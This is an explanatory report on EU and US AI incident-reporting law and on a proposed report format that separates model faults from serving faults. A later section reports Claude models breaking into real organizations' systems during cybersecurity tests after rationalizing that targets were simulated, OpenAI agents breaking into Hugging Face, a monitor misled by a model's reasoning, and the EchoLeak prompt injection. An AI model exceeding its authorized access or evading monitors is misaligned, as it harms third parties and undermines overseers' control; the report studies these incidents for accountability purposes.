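| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
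| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; measures to support staff knowledge of AI |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI model providers |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties for AI systems; Commission powers to enforce the model rules |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, if made for this or lacking adequate safeguards; end of the extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
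| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for models placed on the market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules, including Article 25, for regulated products |

Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether moving an old system to a host with different serving settings would count as a significant design change.

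The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and AI Act deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The cooking assistant's remaining duties

The cooking assistant is probably not high-risk. Giving recipes is not one of the uses in Annex III, and a stand-alone app isn't a safety component of a regulated product. A wrong recipe can endanger health, and the Omnibus counts a component as a safety component if its failure would do so, but that matters only if the component is part of a product that the listed safety laws cover and that needs an outside safety assessment.

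The business could change this through its marketing. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional material, so an app sold as a tool for managing severe allergies might be a medical device, which could make it high-risk. The same question could arise under Article 25 if a hospital repurposed the ordinary assistant to plan patients' diets.

As long as the assistant remains an ordinary recipe app, it isn't a high-risk system, so most of the Act's safety duties don't apply. The business doesn't need a risk management system, human oversight or a conformity assessment, and it doesn't have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy and robustness or follow the high-risk rules on logging and incident reporting. Article 25 doesn't require a written agreement with the host either.

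The business still has transparency duties. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that, since August 2, 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Slaughter and May report that the Commission has exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer, but many recipes are longer.

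Marking plain text is difficult for a business that doesn't run its own model. A statistical watermark slightly changes which tokens the server picks, and the host controls that step. The business could insert invisible characters instead, but these are easy to lose and can interfere with searching and copying. The Act therefore gives the business a duty that it may need the host's help to perform, without clearly requiring the host to help.

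The developer still has its Article 53 duties, though fewer of them if it qualifies for the open-source exemption. The host probably breached no duty under the Act by silently removing the allergy message. The business may also have complied fully, even though its customer was hospitalized, if it told its customers that they were talking to an AI and marked the recipe properly.

### What the Commission can enforce

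The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and require developers to reduce risks or recall a model. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models placed on the market since August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

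So far the AI Office has mostly worked through technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It expected to intensify these discussions after August 2026 and reserve its formal powers for cases where cooperation fails. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

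The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems. With some exceptions, the Office is now solely responsible for systems whose provider also developed the model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It is also responsible for those within very large online platforms and search engines, which should include Grok on X. National authorities supervise most other systems, including the cooking assistant. The Office's detailed procedures for its cases were still in draft when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) appeared in November.

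For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises and order an "operator" to explain its system and preserve documents and data. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorized representative, importer or distributor. The AI Office could therefore order xAI to keep Grok's serving logs. An independent host that has none of these roles is not an operator, so a national authority investigating the cooking assistant might have to ask the business for the host's settings, which the business may never have known.

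## Who must report an incident, and by when

The law usually gives companies days to report a serious AI incident, but it can take weeks to find out whether the weights, the inference provider or the application failed. Companies will therefore often have to file the first report before they know the cause. None of the rules in the table below requires a company to report merely because it runs someone else's model, so an inference provider may have no duty to tell anyone about a serving fault, even though it has the best evidence of it.

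| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Must the report give a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority or, for some systems, the AI Office | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A likely link between the system and the harm is enough |
| AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, under the Code, though it can follow later |
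| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |

### Serious incidents in high-risk systems

Under the AI Act's definition, which the European Commission reproduces, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these outcomes:

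- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) clarifies some of them. It was still a draft when Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed it after the Digital Omnibus, so the details may change.

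According to the draft, a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. A serving fault counts as much as a model fault, whether the provider runs the servers or rents them. Harm to health is serious if, for instance, it is life-threatening or puts someone in the hospital.

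"Indirectly" covers harm that happens through someone else's decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical scan and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft's test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and a probable link is enough. The draft excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors.

In another invented case, a company sells a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use under the Act, and runs it on an independent host. The host silently drops the start of a long transcript, where the caller mentioned chest pain. The system gives the call a low priority, the ambulance arrives late, and the patient suffers lasting heart damage. This would be a serious incident even though a human dispatcher sent the ambulance.

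The company can reach that conclusion without finding the faulty layer. Even if the dropped text and a badly written system prompt would each have caused the wrong ranking alone, the company still has to report, because Article 73 requires only that a correct ranking would probably have prevented the damage.

The test works less well when the two faults are in different companies' systems. If either system alone would have caused the harm, both companies can read the test literally and conclude that they have nothing to report. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* makes the related criticism that the draft assumes one system and one failure, when some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting.

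The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 73. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it will have little or no effect until the first of those rules apply in December 2027.

### When the 15 days start

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from when it "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. For a death, a suspected causal link is enough to require a report, and the limit is 10 days.

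Suppose the emergency service, which is the AI Act deployer, connects the late ambulance to the ranking on March 3 and tells the company on March 5. The report is due by March 18 if the 15 days run from when the service knew, or by March 20 if only the company's own knowledge counts. The Act's wording arguably allows either reading. The draft guidance counts from the provider's awareness, but the company would be safer using the earlier date. Both dates are outer limits, so if the company sees on March 6 that the ranking probably delayed the ambulance, it has to report then.

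A company must report a serious incident immediately once a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely. It might argue that the 15-day limit starts only when it has proved the link, since causation is part of the definition and it isn't "aware" of a serious incident until then. That argument is weak because the report would already be due before the 15 days began.

Fifteen days is often too short to find the faulty layer. Anthropic took about a month to fix its routing bug in 2025, and developers misdiagnosed the Gemma 3 attention bug in vLLM for months. Article 73 lets the provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, so it may well act before the engineers have found the cause.

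The Commission published a draft reporting template along with the guidance. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Under an amendment in the European Union's Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office report to the Office instead.

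### Logs and notice along the supply chain

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the AI Act deployer to keep those logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. In the emergency-call case, the host controls the serving logs, so neither the company nor the emergency service has to keep them, and the host has no duty of its own to do so. Article 12 also describes the events in general terms, so a company could probably comply without saving the exact token sequence that would reveal the missing text.

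Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it must file the report itself. A provider that corrects a non-compliant system must tell its distributors and deployers. These duties don't extend to the inference provider or the model's developer. The emergency-call company would have to ask the host what happened and rely on the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

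The Omnibus postponed these duties along with the other high-risk rules.

### Fixing the bug without destroying the evidence

The emergency-call company will want the host to immediately stop dropping text, because the next caller may also be having a heart attack. But until the company has informed the authorities, Article 73 forbids it to carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

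Read literally, this covers only investigations, not repairs such as rolling back a faulty update. But in its draft guidance, the Commission counts any change that could impair the assessment as an alteration, including software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. Rolling back a serving bug usually means changing the software or its configuration, so on this reading the company has to inform the authorities first.

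The company only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. It can send an incomplete report and, minutes later, ask the host to roll back the update. Leaving the bug in place to preserve evidence would be hard to defend, since Article 20 requires providers to correct or disable a non-compliant high-risk system immediately.

Before the rollback, the host should copy the faulty software, its configuration and the logs. Ideally, it would also take one affected server out of service and leave it unchanged, because a copy may not reproduce the fault. Even turning on a debugger can change how a bug like Anthropic's sampling bug behaves.

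This duty applies to the provider of the system, not the host. A host that updates its inference engine weekly could remove a fault before anyone connects it to an injury, and Article 73 would not prohibit this.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, already requires developers of the most capable models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

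The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, does. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists the Code's limits as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also sets limits of two days for critical infrastructure and 10 for a death. Reports should include a root cause analysis, covering the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, which is a more realistic schedule for diagnosing a serving fault.

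A serving fault in the developer's own product should usually count. Article 55 applies to models and the definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, but a developer's chatbot is an AI system built on its model. If a faulty sampler turns a refusal into dangerous instructions, the model is still involved. The 2023 ChatGPT bug that exposed users' data is a harder case because the model played no part in it.

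An independent host has no reporting duty under Article 55, even if its own mistake caused the harm. The developer may have to report the incident if it finds out. The Code suggests that developers watch the news and incident databases and make it easy for downstream companies and users to report problems. For an open-weight model, those may be the developer's only ways of learning about an incident.

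The reporting duty in Article 55 also depends on whether the model is on the EU market. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, and The Next Web identifies this as a possible gap in the reporting duty. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

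OpenAI later filed an EU report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web points out that nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover far fewer incidents. California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A host that trained nothing is not one of them. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving its own frontier model, which the law defines as any of the following:

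- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime or loss of control. A developer therefore has to report a serving fault in its own product only if the fault leads to one of the listed events. A bug that deleted part of a medical conversation and killed one patient probably wouldn't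 qualify, although someone could try to describe it as loss of control.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the threat is imminent, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York will use the same term and a shorter deadline. The final RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, uses some key definitions from California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the deadline as 72 hours. The reporting duty covers all frontier developers, not only the large ones, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* adds that the law doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class.

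Neither New York nor California requires the report to identify a cause. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, New York's form must include four items: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's law lists the same four. Both states must also accept reports from the public, so a host, a deployer or an injured user can choose to file one.

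Hochul's signing statement for the first version of New York's law, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), covers frontier models that an unaffiliated company has modified. The developer's report on such a model may describe the limits of what the developer knows. This would help a developer whose open weights had caused a disaster on someone else's servers, but the state would still have to get the missing facts from the host.

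An injured person is unlikely to learn much from these filings because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send lawmakers a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Companies should check its reporting rules separately, because California and New York chose different deadlines.

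### Reports on the cooking assistant

In the cooking case, it isn't clear that anyone has to file a report. Article 73 doesn't apply because the assistant is an ordinary recipe app, even though the recipe was a cause of the user's hospitalization, which would count as serious harm to health under the Commission's draft. If the business had marketed the app for managing allergies and it counted as a medical device, the injury would fall under the reporting rules for medical devices, and Article 73 would require reports only of fundamental rights breaches.

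The developer would have to report under Article 55 only if its model posed systemic risk and the developer knew of the case. It never saw the conversation, so it would probably learn of the case only from the business or the press. The American laws don't apply, because the injury is not a critical safety incident.

Two other EU laws could matter. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and another month for the final report. Dropping old messages because of a context limit is a malfunction but probably not a security incident. If an attacker had caused it, the business might have to report it.

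The General Product Safety Regulation is a closer fit. Since December 2024, it has required manufacturers of consumer products to notify the authorities "without undue delay" of accidents that seriously harm someone's health. It defines a product as an "item", and it is debatable whether that includes an app that only supplies text. A cautious business would notify the authorities anyway. The host has no comparable duty unless it counts as the manufacturer, so a report to the authorities about a dangerous recipe might omit the context limit.

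## Writing an incident report that separates model faults from serving faults

Even if the cooking business knew the host's context limit, its report could leave the limit out, because the best-known reporting schemes have no question about it. Their questions cover who developed the AI system and who deployed it, and in some schemes whether the model was involved. None of those questions fits well when an inference provider runs a working model badly.

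### What existing schemes record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors tag each case with a developer, a deployer, the harmed parties and the "implicated systems". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines these roles broadly, so that a developer can be whoever supplied the technology and a deployer can be whoever operated it. An inference provider arguably did both. One editor might list it as a developer and another as a deployer, while a third might put its service under implicated systems. Often the provider will be missing, because editors may tag only what their sources establish, and a news story about a dangerous AI-generated recipe is unlikely to identify whose servers produced it.

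Under the guide, editors should also leave out degraded performance unless it had meaningful consequences. This keeps trivial complaints out of a database of harms, but it would probably exclude Anthropic's three bugs of 2025. The database therefore can't show how common serving faults are.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes a form meant for use across borders from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Seven of its 29 items are mandatory. In optional boxes, the reporter can link the incident to the training data, the model, improper use or the interaction of several AI systems. The developer and deployer share a single optional field. There is no box for the software and hardware that run the model, so someone who knows only that an AI suggested peanuts may well tick the model box. A careful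 reporter could describe the context limit under "steps to reproduce the incident", but a regulator counting ticked boxes would miss it.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's form with two others and proposes its own. The European Commission's form has fields for a product's serial number and software version, and for the likely cause. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, wants documents such as model cards, which describe a model as its developer released it, not as a host ran it.

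The template from Sidhu and colleagues handles uncertainty better. Reporters can mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, and file an initial report, follow-ups and a final version. But its list of suspected causes has the same gap. Both the host's truncation and a badly written system prompt could go under "system issue" or "deployment context", so the ticked box wouldn't show which company to ask.

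The proposal that comes closest is by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It sorts causes into three groups:

- system factors, such as training data, the system prompt and "scaffolding", the code that carries text and tool calls to and from the model;
- contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available;
- cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, decides badly or carries out an action incorrectly.

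Ezell and colleagues also want reports to give the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed, which would help with many serving faults. Their list of causes, which they say is not exhaustive, has no category for the host, the inference engine or numerical precision. In the cooking case, an investigator who saw only the conversation on the user's screen might record a cognitive error, a failure to notice the allergy, although the model never received the message that mentioned it. For an investigator who also had the server's logs, the nearest category would probably be faulty scaffolding. That would point to the cooking business, since the company that builds an application usually writes its scaffolding.

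### A format with room for the serving stack

No authority requires the format below. It borrows from the proposals by Sidhu, Ezell and their colleagues and adds the information an investigator needs to tell a serving fault from a model fault. The last column shows which parts are additions.

| Field | What to enter | Added to the published proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Name, version and a hash of the weight files | The hash |
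| Server and route | The company that ran the weights; any reseller or gateway; any retries or backup hosts | All of it |
| Serving settings | Engine and version, chat template, precision of weights and cache, context limit, sampling settings and seed | Everything except the sampling settings and seed |
| Application | Version, system prompt, stored memory, tools and filters | Nothing |
| Observed behavior | What the system did and what harm followed, without explanations | Nothing |
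| Reference result | Failures and total runs when a trusted installation gets the same input | All of it |
| Layers swapped | Every change tested and its result, including changes that had no effect | All of it |
| Contributing causes | Each suspected cause, with a confidence level and the evidence for it | The evidence for each cause |
| Control | Who could have changed each cause before the incident | All of it |
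| Unknowns | What is missing and who may have it | Who may have it |
| Revisions | Date and reason for each change, with the old text kept | Keeping the old text |

A file's hash changes if even one number in the file does. If the host's copy has the same hash as the developer's published files, the host had the official weights. A mismatch doesn't prove the host did anything wrong, because quantizing the weights or converting them to another file format also changes the hash. Customers of a closed model can't compute a hash and have to rely on the developer's version name.

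For each serving setting, the reporter should say whether the application requested it or the host confirmed it. The requested and confirmed settings can differ, as Epoch AI found with gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock.

The observed behavior field is separate from the causes because the first person to report an incident often sees only symptoms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Any reason the model gives for what it did also belongs under observed behavior, because it is another output and may be wrong.

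Four confidence levels are probably enough for the causes:

- Confirmed: records from the incident show the fault, and correcting it in a test stops the harm or makes it much rarer.
- Probable: a controlled test supports the cause, but the records or the test conditions are incomplete.
- Possible: the cause fits the symptoms, but nobody has tested it.
- Unlikely: the records or tests count against it. The entry should give the number of runs.

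The control field can list several companies for one cause. With Kimi K2's template problem, it would list Moonshot, vLLM's developers and any host that could have tested the combination before taking customers. A company listed here could have changed something, but it did not necessarily break a legal duty.

Jankov and Piernot point out that the company that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The unknowns field should therefore name whoever might have each missing item, so the reporter can ask for it before it disappears.

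Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems in spring 2026 already does much of this. It gives the dates of each change, the models affected and the software version with the last fix, so users can check whether a bad session fell within one of those periods. It also says that the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning arose where the application's context handling, the API and the model's extended thinking met, a detail that would be lost on a form that allowed only one faulty layer.

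### The cooking assistant on day 1 and day 21

Suppose the cooking business writes its first report the day after the injury and revises it three weeks later, once the host has handed over its logs. The details and test results below are invented.

| Field | Day 1 | Day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | Name from the host's price list; hash unknown | The host's hash matches the developer's files |
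| Server and route | Host known; no gateway | Unchanged |
| Serving settings | Temperature of 0.7 requested; the rest unknown | Host confirms the temperature, official template, 16-bit weights and a limit of 8,192 tokens. It drops the oldest messages but keeps the system prompt. The developer specifies 32,768 tokens. |
| Application | Version 3.2; the allergy is stored only in the conversation | Unchanged |
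| Observed behavior | Recipe contained peanuts although the user had mentioned an allergy; user hospitalized | Unchanged |
| Reference result | Not tested | Peanuts in 2 of 400 recipes with the full conversation, compared with 62 of 400 on the host |
| Layers swapped | None; three repeat requests to the host produced no peanuts | Reference given the shortened conversation: 59 of 400. Host with a higher limit: 3 of 400. Allergy added to the system prompt on the original host: 2 of 400. |
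| Contributing causes | Model ignored the allergy: possible. Message lost before it reached the model: possible. | Host dropped the message: confirmed. Application didn't store the allergy separately: confirmed. Model ignored the allergy: unlikely, since the log shows that it never received the message. |
| Control | Not yet clear | Host: context limit and truncation. Business: storage of the allergy and choice of host. |
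| Unknowns | The exact text the model received. The host may have it but deletes logs after 30 days. | Whether the host had published its limit at the time |
| Revisions | First version | Causes revised after the host supplied its logs; day 1 text kept |

The entry about the host's logs is the most useful one on day 1, because the business can still ask the host to save them. The three clean repeats are much less informative. The host's setup produces peanuts in 62 of 400 runs, or 15.5%, so three repeats would all be free of peanuts about 60% of the time even if the fault was still there.

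By day 21, the swaps have shown that the missing text accounts for nearly all of the difference between the host and the reference. When the reference received the shortened conversation, it suggested peanuts about as often as the host did. The host's engine is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Raising the host's limit brought its rate down to about the reference's level on the full conversation. So did putting the allergy in the system prompt, which the host never drops. Either correction would probably have prevented the injury, so this is both a serving fault and an application fault.

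The excess fraction is (15.5 − 0.5)/15.5, or about 97%, with a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 99%. Under the usual assumptions for an excess fraction, this is the probability that the failure would not have happened if the message had not been lost. The two failures on the reference are still worth reporting to the developer because they show that the model occasionally ignores an allergy it has received, which could hurt another user.

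### A misconfigured test and a misaligned model

A real case from 2026 was harder to classify. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet.

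Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model in a test. On this view, the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told, although the post criticized how far one of them went.

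In September, Anthropic took a harsher view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

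The tests behind this change resemble the layer swaps in the cooking case, except that Anthropic mostly kept the weights fixed and changed the model's input. The most worrying results came from Claude Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model, given each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly stated that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps. Stronger signs that the targets were real made it more likely to acknowledge this but had no clear effect on its actions. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the targets were real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

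Applying the four confidence levels to Anthropic's evidence gives at least four contributing causes. The ratings come from this report's synthesis, not from Anthropic.

| Contributing cause | Confidence and evidence | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection | Confirmed. The models could not have reached outside systems without it. | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Prompt that denied internet access and set no limits on targets | Probable. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next step. | Anthropic |
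| The models' conduct | Probable. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. | Anthropic |
| No safeguards to block attacks | Probable. Filters used on a released model would have blocked the three incidents studied in depth. | Anthropic, which had left them off on purpose to measure the models' abilities |

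The first two causes were application faults, because they concerned the tools and instructions around the model. Nothing in either account suggests that the serving stack failed. The third was a model fault, rated only "probable" because the replication was a simulation and Anthropic is unsure how well the results carry over to real systems.

Someone filling in a single "root cause" box would have to choose between "misconfiguration" and "misaligned model", and either choice could lead to an incomplete repair. If they wrote "misconfiguration", the obvious response would be to close the connection and leave the model unchanged. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions. If they wrote "misaligned model",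 the obvious response would be to train a better one. But the newer models still took harmful action in about 30% of the simulated runs, so the next open connection could cause another incident.

The models behaved differently, so a single entry for their conduct would be too broad. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped once it realized its target was real, though it carried on in most replays. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A good report would have an entry for each model's conduct and list the origin of that conduct under unknowns.

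The number of incidents also changed. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, among transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Someone who read only the July post would have the wrong count and a cause the company no longer stands by. A report should therefore show its revisions prominently and keep the earlier text for comparison.

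### Incentives to blame the wrong layer

Haste seems at least as good an explanation as self-interest for why Anthropic's July account blamed the infrastructure. A company that sells a model has a reason to do so, because customers may forgive a wrong network setting more easily than a reckless model, and Anthropic listed the operational explanation among the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But the company also says it was hurrying to disclose the incidents, and it published the less flattering conclusion itself within two months.

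Other companies may prefer to blame the model. A host can tell an unhappy customer that AI sometimes makes mistakes, which is true and easy to believe. If the model's weights are open, its developer may never hear of the accusation. A company that trains and serves its own model could also use the model's unpredictability to draw attention away from careless engineering.

This form would make some false claims easier to catch, though it can't make companies honest. Each company would fill in the settings it controls, and someone else would repeat at least one of the tests. In the cooking case, the business could repeat a test itself by running the open weights on the full conversation. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The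 agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyze it.

An outside check is also useful because the company's own tools may share the model's errors. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade its results and could not check every grade by hand. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, so the monitor missed the incident.

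Database editors face a related problem when they use company statements. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be an authority on what it did and still protect itself when describing who was responsible. They recommend combining its statements with independent reporting.

Naming the right company may not achieve much by itself. Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The response depended heavily on context, including who built the technology and who was harmed. Still, if several reports named the same host, other customers could notice the pattern and test that host's service.

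### Trade secrets, privacy and security

A full report could reveal how a host keeps its costs down, or show an attacker which filter to avoid. It could also expose the injured person's private information. In the cooking case, the exact token sequence contains someone's medical history. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even from anonymized data.

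These are good reasons to write two versions of the report. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report itself and keeping fuller records for investigators who ask for them. For serious incidents, they also propose secure access to the system. The public version of the cooking assistant report could say that the host's context limit was shorter than the developer's and that the host dropped a safety-critical message. It could leave out the conversation and the rest of the host's configuration.

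The host could also publish a hash of its confidential configuration file. A court or regulator that later obtained the file could then check that the host hadn't altered it since. Before hashing the file, the host should add a long random number to it, or a competitor could guess likely settings, hash each guess and look for a match.

Too much redaction makes a report useless for finding the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which a malicious email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices described what happened but left out the logs and the model's reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognize the malicious instructions or had recognized them and complied anyway. Those failures may need different repairs.

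### Lawsuits and the example of aviation

The hardest objection to answer is that a candid report may help someone sue the company that wrote it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. Careful wording helps only a little. A host can write that raising its context limit prevents the harm without admitting negligence, but the injured person's lawyer will still find that sentence useful.

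Aviation deals with this partly by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for investigating air accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, but lawyers can still use the factual records its investigators collect.

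Aviation investigators also look for causes of an accident at several levels. Ezell and colleagues describe a widely used classification that covers the organization, its supervisors, the conditions before the accident and the unsafe act itself. An AI incident report does the same when it lists a network setting, a prompt and the model's conduct side by side.

Lawmakers could apply the separation to AI reports by letting courts see the settings and test results while protecting the company's own analysis of causes and control. In the cooking case, an injured person would lose less than it might seem, because the test results already point strongly to the host. The rule would work less well where the facts are ambiguous and the company's analysis is the only guide to who was responsible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats the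 policy goal as one of seven design dimensions. A system meant mainly for learning could reasonably protect more of a report than one meant for enforcement.

Aviation investigators are also independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and the law gives them access to the wreckage and the flight recorders. New rules of evidence wouldn't provide that independence or access for AI incidents. METR has access to Anthropic's transcripts because Anthropic agreed to it. In the cooking case, nobody could compel the host to cooperate without going to a court or an authority. Until that changes, a company's lawyers may well advise it to leave the causes field blank. The company could still fill in the settings and save the exact input so that someone else could run the tests later.

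## Who pays for injury under EU product liability law

An injured person may be able to claim compensation even if nobody broke the AI Act or had to report the incident. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and counts software as a product. In the cooking case, the user could probably recover the full amount from the business, and probably from the host as well, without knowing about the context limit. The new rules apply from December 9, 2026, so no court has yet decided how they treat hosts or weights.

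A claim depends on seven questions.

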